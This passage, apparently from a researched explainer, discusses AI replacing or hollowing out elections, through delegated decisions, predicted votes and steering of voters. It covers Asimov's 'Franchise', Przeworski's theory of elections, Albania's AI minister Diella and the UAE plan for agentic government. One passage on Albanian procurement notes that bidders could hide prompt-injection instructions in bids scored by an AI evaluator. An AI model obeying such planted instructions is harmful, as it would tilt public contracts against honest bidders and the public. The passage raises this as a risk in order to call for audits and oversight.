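# Government by AI without elections: automated decisions, predicted votes and steered voters

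## What elections do and how AI could weaken them

In government by AI without elections, automated systems, or the people who control them, take over political decisions that used to depend on voters. A state could get there by abolishing elections, ignoring them, or continuing to hold them when they no longer decide anything. Isaac Asimov imagined one version in his 1955 short story "Franchise", set in the United States of 2008. The country is an "electronic democracy" in which nobody casts a ballot. A giant computer named Multivac picks one citizen as the voter of the year, questions him, and uses his answers to work out the result of every election in the country.

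The citizen is Norman Muller, a clerk in Indiana. He is the "most representative" American that year, though not especially clever or well informed. He spends three hours connected to the machine, according to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, and afterwards remembers one question, about the price of eggs. He never picks a candidate. The story ends with the announcement that the nation has exercised its "free, untrammeled franchise" through him.

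Daniel Solove, a law professor who writes the TeachPrivacy blog, quotes the story's account of how this system developed. People were impatient for results, so engineers built machines that compared the first few votes with earlier votes from the same places and computed the winner. Multivac, which came later, needed only one voter. It already held most of the information, and that voter, Muller, supplied only the "certain imponderable attitudes of mind" that the data lacked.

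The early part of that history was real. CBS used a UNIVAC computer to forecast the 1952 presidential election, and the Computer History Museum's *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* covers that forecast. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces the story to the same forecast and to the pollster George Gallup's correct call of Roosevelt's victory in 1936. A related practice today is using chatbots to imitate survey respondents. *AI can't replace polling* (2025), by the pollster G. Elliott Morris, opens with "Franchise" and argues that the imitations give inaccurate answers.

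Elections still take place after they are forecast, but Asimov imagined a forecast that replaces the vote. If a machine can accurately predict how everybody would vote, the argument goes, voting adds only cost. This assumes that people's wishes are fully formed before anybody votes, and that an election does nothing except report them. Democratic theory gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### What a vote does besides reporting wishes

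An election gives some people permission to coerce others. In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski writes, "Voting authorizes compulsion." Governments jail people, take their money and regulate their private lives, including those who voted against them. Discussion may improve a decision, but if people still disagree afterwards, the authority to overrule the minority comes from counting votes. This is one source of legitimacy, the quality that gives a government the right to rule and gives citizens reason to accept its decisions. Przeworski doubts that people obey because they took part, and knows of no evidence that they do.

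An election can also remove a government without bloodshed. Przeworski takes this argument from the philosopher Karl Popper and applies it to a case with almost no democracy left, in which a coin toss decides whether the government stays. Citizens could not reward or punish anyone, and rulers would have no electoral reason to behave well. Yet the toss might still keep the peace, because the losing side has a chance of winning later and may do better by waiting than by fighting.

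The mathematics is short. In each round the winner takes a share x of whatever there is to divide, with x between one half and 1, and the loser gets 1 − x. The sitting government wins the next toss with probability e. Playing by the rules is then worth

- to the winner: D_W = x + V_W(e, x)
- to the loser: D_L = (1 − x) + V_L(1 − e, x)

where V is the present value of all later rounds. If R_W and R_L are what each side expects to get from violence, the peace holds as long as D_W > R_W and D_L > R_L.

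How much depends on e can be seen in an example with invented numbers. Suppose the winner takes 80 percent of the pie each round, and each round counts for nine tenths of the one before it, so that the whole pie over all rounds is worth 10. With a fair coin, playing by the rules is worth 4.7 to today's loser. If whoever is in government wins 95 tosses in a hundred, this falls to about 3.4. A loser who expects 4 from a rebellion would therefore accept defeat when the coin is fair but rebel when it favors the government this heavily.

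So losers accept a result partly because they can hope to reverse it, and anything that makes the incumbents' victory near certain weakens that reason. *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism* (Przeworski, Rivero and Xi, 2015) derives a related condition: the more an election would change policy, the lower the incumbents' chance of winning must be for all sides to respect the outcome. Consistent with this, Przeworski's 1999 essay reports that democracies fell more often when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature.

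Przeworski argues that a vote, unlike a coin toss, carries information. From the result, the losers learn how many people they would face in a fight, and the winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they took too much or cancelled the next election. Dictatorships lack this information and need secret police to gather it. Przeworski concedes that vote counts no longer measure each side's fighting strength once war depends on professionals and technology, but he says votes still reveal what people value and what would make them revolt.

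Even if a forecast matched the vote exactly, the losers would find it harder to believe than a count of paper ballots that their own party's observers watched. In "Franchise", a defeated candidate would have nothing to inspect, because Muller has to swear to keep the questions and his answers secret. The secrecy is meant to stop anyone from putting pressure on the men who service Multivac.

Information about what people want is still what a good model could best supply, but it would not make a government accountable. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1999 book on representation, Manin, Przeworski and Stokes call a government responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens signal they prefer, whether through votes, polls or protest. They call it accountable if citizens can tell whether it serves them and can keep it or throw it out accordingly. In the wider sense, accountability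 means that those who decide must explain themselves and that others can sanction or remove them. A government can be responsive without being accountable. *Introduction* notes that "Dictators can also be representative", since a dictator may know what people want and choose to do it. Citizens then depend on who the dictator happens to be. Citizens would be in the same position under a ruler who had a model of public opinion and faced no election, however accurate the model.

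The other assumption behind Multivac, that the wishes are already there to be read, has a problem even before politics is considered. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three candidates. Four voters rank a first, then b, then c. Two rank b first, then c, then a. One ranks c first, then b, then a. If only first places count, a wins with four of seven. If a first place is worth two points and a second place one, b beats a by nine points to eight. Even a machine that knew all seven rankings perfectly would have to choose a counting rule, and the winner would depend on that choice.

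The rankings people give also change with the options in front of them, whether others are watching, and what they have recently heard and argued about. Revel and Pénigaud rely on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who describes democracy as a process in which people form opinions and a common will. People raise problems and reasons informally in cafés, unions and newspapers. Parliaments, ministries and courts turn some of these into binding decisions, which they have to justify. On this account, people work out much of what they want while arguing about it, and an election sets a date by which they have to make up their minds. A model that replaced the election would have to predict what citizens would have come to think if there had been a campaign.

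*Elections. Nothing More, Nothing Less* (Verret-Hamelin, 2020) reviews Przeworski's later book on elections and describes its position as modest. In the review's summary, elections give voters only imperfect control over those in power and do not cancel the political effects of inequality, but we know of no better way to settle conflicts without arms. The case against replacing elections rests less on how well they express the popular will than on what else would be lost, such as a peaceful way to settle conflicts.

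### Three routes around the voter

AI could take decisions out of voters' hands in three ways.

A **delegated decision** is a public decision made by an AI or other automated system, with or without human sign-off. The system may be a fixed formula, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots, trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), or an AI agent, which carries out a series of actions by itself. Delegation threatens authorisation and peaceful removal, because voters can dismiss a minister and still have the same system making decisions under the next one. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI already helps governments allocate resources and informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. It adds that no established science determines which goal a system that optimises a society should pursue.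 Someone therefore has to choose the goal, and that choice is political.

**Predicted votes.** A predicted vote is a model's estimate of how a citizen would vote, used to replace or complete the actual vote. Multivac extrapolates from one man to everybody. Current research tends instead to give each citizen a digital twin, a model built from one person's data and meant to answer or choose as that person would. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2026) describes such twins as "intermediaries or assistants" for each voter, and a further proposal would let the twins vote. Predicted votes may preserve some of the information that an election carries, but they threaten the forming of opinions, the power to remove a government, and the losers' reasons to accept defeat.

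**Steering** is influence by an AI system that moves voters toward a particular party, candidate or policy, whether or not anyone intended it. People still vote and officials still count the votes honestly, but steering threatens how people form opinions and the information the result provides. If it regularly favours the incumbents, it also takes away the losers' hope of winning next time. Persuasion is an ordinary part of politics, but it becomes a problem when one system talks to a large part of the electorate and pushes it the same way.

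### Elections that no longer decide

Empty elections existed before computers. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) reports that, as of 2008, sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had never peacefully transferred power from one party to another through an election. Many of these countries hold votes, but their governments cannot lose them.

AI adds three ways to reach the same condition without stuffing a ballot box. Automated decisions may leave elected officials with little to decide. Predicted votes may settle policy between elections, making the actual vote look like a formality. Or campaigns may run through systems that favor one side. Fereniki Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, worries about a milder form, online consultation that gives citizens the illusion of taking part while their contributions change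 nothing.

A ruler who claims to know exactly what the people want can also use that claim against the opposition. Revel and Pénigaud follow the political theorist Bernard Manin in defending the gap between a government and the people it governs. As long as the gap is visible, critics can say that the government has misread the people. If a model supposedly represents everyone's views, the gap appears to close, and opponents seem to be contradicting the people themselves.

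### Advice and output that takes effect

Much depends on whether an official reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an AI system by its ability to infer outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. As Panagopoulou notes, this puts all of them in one class, though their political consequences differ greatly. An elected official who reads a recommendation can reject it, has to defend the choice in public, and may lose office over it. When the output takes effect automatically, a benefit stops or a permit lapses before anyone has made a choice they could defend.

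*What Would Happen If We Let Robots Pick Our Next President* (Vyacheslav Polonski, 2016) uses a scenario set in 2020 to show how small the step is from recommending a vote to casting it. A personal assistant recommends that its user vote for the Democrats, based on her past views and on data about other voters in the state. A message then offers to cast the vote for her, and she taps "agree". Her choice stays the same, but she loses the chance to change her mind.

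Human oversight and contestability protect people after that step. Human oversight is a person's authority and practical ability to check, stop or reverse an automated decision. An official who signs thousands of results a day without time to read them has the authority but not the practical ability. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

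Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of opinion to guide decisions, but never as binding instructions. They take seriously the argument that majority voting is crude and its result depends on the procedure, so a finer method should replace it. They reply that citizens can see how a vote treats them as equals, while nobody can check how a language model weighs their words. They add that a model can offer a plausible justification for any output, which is not the same as being accountable for it.

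Some of these arguments could become outdated. Better tools might show how a model reached its result, and a law could hold a named official responsible for it. The argument about removal is more durable because it does not depend on the model's quality. Someone would still have to run even a perfect forecast, and those best placed to do so are the people whose jobs are at stake.

### What has happened and what has not

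Ten cases show how far the three routes reach, and seven of them are factual. Albania has a virtual minister. Australia ran Robodebt, an automated benefits programme that broke the law. Researchers have measured how accurately models predict individual citizens and how much chatbots shift voters' opinions. A Dutch test examined chatbots as voting advisers, Brazil has banned chatbots from recommending candidates, and European law limits automated decisions and political manipulation. The experimental findings are facts only about experiments, and a chatbot that shifts opinions in a study has not yet swung an election.

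Two cases are plans. The United Arab Emirates intends to run half of its government on AI agents, while letting digital twins vote is only a proposal from researchers. The tenth case is a pair of scenarios about a state that no longer needs its citizens. Both scenarios are arguments about what could happen, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

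## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system the title of minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama said the system, called Diella (Albanian for "sun"), would take charge of public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. That would have delegated decisions to AI on a large scale. More than a year later, people still decide who gets the contracts, and Diella's known work is helping users of a government website.

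### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella went online in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for documents and use public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) runs the portal and built the chatbot. According to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*, AKSHI used models from Microsoft and from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Diella began with text, then gained speech and later a full avatar, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

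The avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha signed a one-year contract for the e-Albania assistant in December 2024, and learned she was also the face of a minister when she watched the cabinet presentation at home. Bisha is suing the government, AKSHI and Rama, among others, for €1 million. The government says the claim has no basis.

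Rama presented the new cabinet on 11 September 2025. He said that with Diella's help, Albania would become "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". The law firm Akin Gump, which quotes him in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), understood Diella's job to be assessing each bid independently and objectively. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, notes that one in four users of public services in Albania admitted paying a bribe in the previous twelve months.

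A week later the avatar appeared on two large screens in parliament and gave a three-minute speech, in which it said it had "no personal ambition or interests". *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They believed the government would use the AI minister to hide corruption, but did not explain how. They also boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

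### Who answers for Diella

A decree by President Bajram Begaj gave Prime Minister Edi Rama legal responsibility for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella, as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The decree did not make the software an officeholder. DW reported that Diella was not in the sixteen-member cabinet that Begaj approved on 15 September. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to the Denver Gazette.

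*Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, cites a page titled "Diella: Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence" on the website of the prime minister's office. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government and that Rama was playing along with the idea that it was.

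Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the opposition called the decree unconstitutional for giving Rama direct responsibility for a virtual ministry. Periskopi's *Berisha sends "Dielle" to Constitutional* reports that Sali Berisha, who leads the Democratic Party, said the party would urgently take the decree to the Constitutional Court. No ruling seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether the party ever filed the case.

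The speech in parliament included a reply of sorts, which was that the constitution mentions duties and accountability but does not mention "chromosomes, of flesh or blood". A program, though, can't be held accountable the way a human minister can. Parliament can question a human minister and prosecutors can charge one, but with Diella both would have to go to Rama.

This leaves voters with somebody to blame, which is the main thing elections need, but it does less for a company that loses a contract because of a software error. Parliament amended the procurement law in 2024 to allow AI. According to *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the European Movement in Albania, the amendments do not say which institution is liable when a system goes wrong, how the state will buy the system, or how anyone will monitor it. Brojka put questions to AKSHI but had received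 no answer when the paper came out in May 2026.

### What Diella decides

Diella has so far done nothing on tenders. In February 2026 Shehu described it as technically still a chatbot and quoted the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, who saw no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own. Brojka believed AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, in which case Diella would not handle the tenders it was supposed to clean up. Brojka calls the announcements political communication bordering on PR.

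The amended law is also more modest than the promise. Brojka lists four uses of AI that it allows:

- helping officials draft requests for proposals
- supporting electronic auctions and the dynamic purchasing system
- freezing and unfreezing a tender automatically when someone files a complaint and the authority responds
- monitoring whether companies carry out their contracts

None of the listed uses has the AI choose a winner independently. The third comes close to delegating a decision, though, because restarting a tender automatically can determine whether a complaint still matters.

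The government's timetable is unclear. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn "of next year", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. This government notice appears to date from September 2026, so that would mean autumn 2027. But on 7 October 2026, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported Ibrahimaj as saying that the use of AI would begin within the autumn.

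Rama's speech in November 2026 fits the later date better. In it, he presented a new model of centralised purchasing, in which one specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, plans and runs purchases for the ministries (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). AI would analyse risks, help write the tender documents and later help run the procedure. Diella would create a virtual file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. Diella would also oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the examination of bids.

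Almost all of this described future plans. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, and he described Diella as still in preparation. In its summary of the event, the agency said technology would support every step while people continued to make the decisions.

At the same event Rama announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", which is to handle a number of procurement processes alongside Diella. As a concession, he said losing bidders would be able to go through a tender's papers one by one. Albeu.com's *Pas "Diellës", krijohet "Gjoni"* (2026), which has a fuller version of his remarks, reports him saying that no process would be locked inside Diella's screen, contrary to what people said when he first floated the idea. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports that he also said decision-making would again belong to humans.

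As far as the public record shows, no AI system had awarded an Albanian tender by November 2026. The system that would handle the bids had not yet been built, and the prime minister no longer said that it would make the decisions.

Rama used the same speech to defend the existing system. He said that 31 percent of procurement procedures used direct negotiation without competition in 2012, and that the share last year was 2.4 percent. Contracts with a single bidder were 23 percent of the total in Albania in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania made a good deal of progress before it used AI to review bids. But the figures only count competition on paper, so they don't show whether it was honest.

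Rama has also promised AI assistants to his party's members of parliament. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, he joked that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, one for each Socialist member. The assistants would follow the sessions, keep a record, tell members what they had missed and suggest whom to answer. He expected them by the end of 2026. They would have no vote, but they would all serve the governing party, and a single supplier could shape how a majority of members understood each debate.

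### The case against the heads of AKSHI

In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the director general and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The group allegedly used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their complaints, so that companies chosen in advance would get the contracts. Rama said "we have to wait and see," according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*.

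IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises what the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, had found by August 2026. Prosecutors allege that officials took kickbacks, some of it cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

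As of that August report, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted any of them, and the investigation was still open. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the chatbot or bought it corruptly. The case matters because the agency whose leaders are accused of rigging tenders is presumably the one that would buy, host and maintain an AI evaluator meant to be incorruptible.

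### What an automated evaluator would fix

The argument for handing tenders to AI is that it could reduce corruption. Officials have to judge, for example, whether a company's experience is "sufficient", and a bidder can pay for a favourable answer. Software cannot take bribes or favour relatives, and it can measure every bid against the same numbers. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought that AI could make assessments more objective in this way and would give outsiders fewer chances to influence the review.

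This removes the bribable evaluator. It does nothing about the person who writes the criteria, and an example with invented numbers shows how much that person can do. Company A offers to build a road for €8 million and gets 60 points out of 100 for experience. Company B asks for €10 million and gets 100 points for experience. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and other bids get proportionally fewer, so A has 100 and B has 80. The winner then depends on the weights:

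| Weight of price | Weight of experience | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 88 | 86 | A |
| 60% | 40% | 84 | 88 | B |

Moving ten percentage points from price to experience costs the public €2 million. The evaluator scored the bids correctly in both rows, and a machine that applied the new weights without bias would also award B the contract. An official who knows the likely bidders can choose weights that favour one of them before the tender opens, or write a specification that only one company meets.

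If corrupt officials favoured certain companies for years without anyone noticing, those companies look like good bidders in the records of past tenders. Brojka warns that a model trained on these records would repeat the preference and help to legitimise it, since the result would seem to come from a neutral machine. The remedy is to filter out problematic tenders before training, but this removes only those that somebody has already flagged, so undetected corruption stays in the data.

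A person who can quietly change the AI evaluator's instructions may be able to tilt every tender it scores, whereas bribing a human panel usually secures only one contract. That person could work for the agency or for the system's supplier. Outsiders may also be able to interfere. EUISS lists prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, among the possible attacks on Diella. Tenders would be exposed to this because companies write their own bids.

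None of these weaknesses is unique to AI. People also write the criteria for human panels, and those panels have bad habits too, so the comparison would depend on which system is easier to check. But better software would not solve the problem raised by the allegations against AKSHI's heads. If prosecutors are right, the scheme worked partly by frightening competitors into withdrawing their complaints, and scoring bids does not reveal why a company gave up. A complaint system that restarts tenders automatically might help the people making the threats, because the tender would resume as soon as the frightened company withdrew its complaint.

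AI may be more useful against corruption when it monitors tenders and people decide the awards. Brojka gives several examples. Brazil's comptroller developed Alice, a system that looks for fraud, Spanish researchers built an early warning system for potentially corrupt tenders, and Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI to do more with its limited staff. A false alarm from such a tool wastes some of an investigator's time, which is less harmful than denying a company a contract it should have won.

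### What an audit would need

The government's answer to these worries is that Diella's decisions will be auditable. IntelliNews adds that it has yet to set out fully how Diella will oversee tenders, so there is little to test the answer against. For a single tender, an auditor would need at least

- the specifications, criteria and weights as they stood when bidding opened, and the name of the official who approved them
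- every bid exactly as the system received it
- the version of the model that scored the bids and the instructions it ran on, stored so that somebody else can repeat the evaluation
- a log of every change or override by a person
- the supplier's information on training data and error rates

Brojka asks for much of this, including an up-to-date record of where in the process the AI works, what role it has and who works with it. If the evaluator is a large language model, the auditor would have to repeat the evaluation many times to see whether the winner changes, because such models can give different answers to the same question.

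A log of final scores would also leave out part of what the system does. EUISS points out that Diella would sort, prioritise and frame information for the officials who formally decide, and it asks whether anyone could trace these "micro-decisions". If twelve companies bid and the software showed an official only the three it ranked highest, human oversight would cover the choice among those three but not the rejection of the other nine.

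The auditor must also be independent of AKSHI and the supplier, and competent enough to challenge the system's decisions. Albania's procurement staff get periodic training on technology, but Brojka could not establish whether it covers the use of AI in public administration. Rama's offer to let losing bidders check the papers by hand is in some ways better than an audit, because they have the strongest reason to find a mistake and do not need to understand the model. But it helps only if the papers give understandable reasons and somebody has the authority to reverse the award. Albania will need such rules anyway, because as a candidate for EU membership it has to adopt European law on AI and automated decisions.

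### AI on the ballot

Albanians never voted on Diella. Rama announced it after his party won the election, and journalists could not tell beforehand whether parliament would vote on the post. In several other places, people have asked voters to put an AI in charge.

AlgorithmWatch traces these attempts back to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber started a petition to put Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the technology company Yandex, on the ballot for the presidential election. There is no sign that he ever tried to submit the candidacy. Later attempts got as far as an actual vote, always with a human being as the legal candidate:

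- In Tama, a city in western Tokyo, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor in 2018 on a promise to let AI shape policy. He came third with about 4,000 votes, roughly 9 percent. He stood again in 2022 and lost.
- In the British general election of 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott ran in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", a chatbot that was to collect residents' views and turn them into policy. He got 179 votes.
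- In Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He got 327 of about 11,000 votes in the primary.

In its 2021 *European Tech Insights* survey, IE University in Spain asked people whether they would replace some national members of parliament with an algorithm. About 51 percent of Europeans were in favour, with support as high as 66 percent in Spain. Support reached 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of respondents in Britain and 60 percent in the United States were against the idea.

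The survey let people imagine a good algorithm replacing politicians they were tired of, while voters in Tama, Brighton and Cheyenne had to judge a particular man with a particular program, usually without a serious party behind him. Many of them would have voted against any outsider. The survey probably reflects distrust of politicians more than trust in machines. That distrust is widespread in Albania, where EUISS reports that 75 percent of citizens distrust political parties and 60 percent distrust parliament. A prime minister can use this distrust to introduce an AI minister without testing whether people would elect one.

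Voters who object to Diella can vote out Rama, who is responsible for it by decree. This remedy depends on elections that both sides accept, and the Democratic Party, which claims irregularities, has not accepted the results of the election that returned him to office. Even so, Albanians have a remedy that citizens of the United Arab Emirates lack. The unelected rulers there plan to run half of the government on AI agents.

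## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government on AI agents

On 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. He described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said that AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention", and that his government would be the first in the world to use them so widely.

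The order came from the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. His brother Sheikh Mansour, a vice president, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. During the two-year project, the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the new system. A minister who holds an agent back because it makes mistakes could therefore look like a poor performer.

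It is unclear what counts as half of government. Al Amir reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that federal bodies completed more than 308 million transactions through 1,633 digital services in a year. If officials count services, they could meet the target by moving 817 rarely used ones to agents, even though these would account for few of the transactions. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, said that 50 percent is achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought that trust and accountability were still obstacles to fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

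The official wording has moved closer to Roushdy's view. By November the target was a transition to models "supported by Agentic AI", which a department could arguably meet by giving its staff a good AI assistant.

### From announcement to strategy

The government spent the first months preparing. On 12 May Al Gergawi said his team was working out what the shift would require and how to carry it out, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In June the government created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data to lead its work on AI and digital government, as Ata reports in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*.

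The project's workstreams include public services and internal operations. More than 300 officials from over 50 federal bodies met in June to plan these two, according to Aletihad's *حكومة الإمارات تعقد ورشة حول تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). A strategic workstream, which includes policy, foresight and measuring the government's performance, followed in August, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Officials there also discussed how to classify tasks, which will presumably determine what an agent may do alone.

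On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole project. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, officials are to cut the time that government operations take by at least half and improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 percent. The second target is unclear. If 80 of every 100 decisions are correct today, a 90 percent improvement would require 152 correct decisions out of 100, which is impossible. It may mean that errors should fall by 90 percent, from 20 to 2, but the government would first have to count today's errors to measure that.

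At the same meeting the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run their agents. It has a single secure entry point, the National AI Gateway, and lets one ministry reuse what another has built. At least 90 percent of the agents are to run inside secure government infrastructure. Two days later the government announced the first 17 companies to join (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local firm Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

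A second group of nine companies will help train more than 80,000 federal employees. Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* names them as Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle also supply the platform, so the officials who are supposed to catch the agents' mistakes will learn about agents partly from its suppliers.

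Little of this seems to be running yet. In September the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, which governs that emirate and not the federation, held its first meeting using an agentic AI platform. The tools shaped the discussion, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The federal Cabinet approved its own AI adviser that month. In May it had approved a first batch of public services with agents, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), but approval does not show that the agents are in use, let alone that they decide anything.

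The most concrete product is Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own language. It should start in March 2027 with services including residency, identity documents and passport renewals, and cover all government services by the end of that year, as Saseendran reports in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. Visitors to the GITEX technology fair in December 2026 could try services from 27 federal bodies, as Ata (2026) reports in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services*.

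### One application from start to finish

The Sheikh Zayed Housing Programme has made more than 75,000 decisions on housing support since 1999, worth over 54 billion dirhams in total. That is an average of about 720,000 dirhams, or almost $200,000, per decision, so a mistake matters a great deal to a family.

Officials say Mira will work out what people need and prepare their documents, using information that government bodies already hold. The Cabinet prepared for this in April with a policy under which agencies collect data once and then share it. The rest of this example is invented and assumes the government does everything Sheikh Mohammed described in April. The right-hand column shows what the system takes over from an official at each step.

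| Step | What the agent does | Discretion that passes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Turns "our flat is too small" into an application for one type of support | Which type of support suits the couple |
| Records | Collects data on income, family and property, and fills in the form | Which record to believe if two disagree, and whether to ask the couple |
| Eligibility | Compares the data with the rules | Whether an unusual case fits, such as a grandmother who lives there half the year |
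| Priority | Scores the couple's need against that of other applicants | How much a disabled child counts compared with a low income |
| Outcome | Approves, refuses, or sends the case to an official | Which cases are doubtful enough for a person to see |
| Notice | Writes the letter | How much the couple learn about the grounds |
| Objection | Sorts complaints and checks the file again | Which complaints deserve a new decision |
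| Adjustment | Changes its scoring after seeing the results | Whether the policy itself should change |

Some of the work involves no discretion. If the income limit is 30,000 dirhams a month and the couple earn 35,000, a clerk would have to refuse them too, and the software will compare the numbers faster and probably more reliably. The last step hands over the most power, though it may look like maintenance. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that AI would evaluate results and "introduce improvements in real time". If an agent learns that large families repay their loans more slowly and ranks those families lower, housing policy will have changed without a minister's decision.

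Mistakes can also go unnoticed because the agent chooses which cases to refer to officials. Suppose 10,000 couples apply in a year. The agent approves 7,000, refuses 2,000 and refers 1,000 to officials, who examine each one carefully. If 5 percent of the refusals are wrong, 100 couples lose support they had a right to, and no official will have looked at their applications. Unless a couple objects, the mistake will go unnoticed. Officials could find some of these mistakes by reviewing a random sample of refusals, which would take up some of the time the agent saved.

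### What officials say about people's role

Huda Al Hashimi, a deputy minister who works on the strategic part of the project, described its principle in August as "human leads, AI enables". In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, spoke of balancing use of the technology with protecting people. The Sky News Arabia headline *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* refers to a "control tower" that will follow the agents' decisions, but neither the tower nor Al Hashimi's principle makes clear who decides about the couple's house.

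Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, published on 8 December 2026, describes a federal decree-law that bars AI systems from exercising a federal body's discretionary powers but allows them to analyse and recommend. The law requires human oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy. People must be told if AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object and ask for a review.

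If this rule were applied strictly, people would still make many of the decisions in the right-hand column. An official would have to decide about the grandmother and the disabled child, with the agent's score as advice. That is hard to reconcile with "autonomous decision-making", unless the autonomy covers only cases like the income limit, where the rules leave no choice.

But the same decree-law lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions without amending the individual laws that govern them. It also rules out treating the use of AI as a transfer of a body's powers, so the housing programme remains legally responsible. That helps a couple who want to complain, but it does not identify who weighed the child against the income. Officials may approve the agent's recommendations without reading them, and a department that makes them take time to think will score worse on speed.

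Much depends on detailed rules that the Cabinet has yet to write. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC argued that governments should establish which decisions a system can make alone, which need human review and which people should lead from the start. He also wanted audits to continue after launch, because bias is a particular concern in a population with so many languages. Other experts asked for working controls in place of policy documents, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026). The Cabinet that set the 50 percent target will also decide how strict those controls are.

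### Drafting laws with AI

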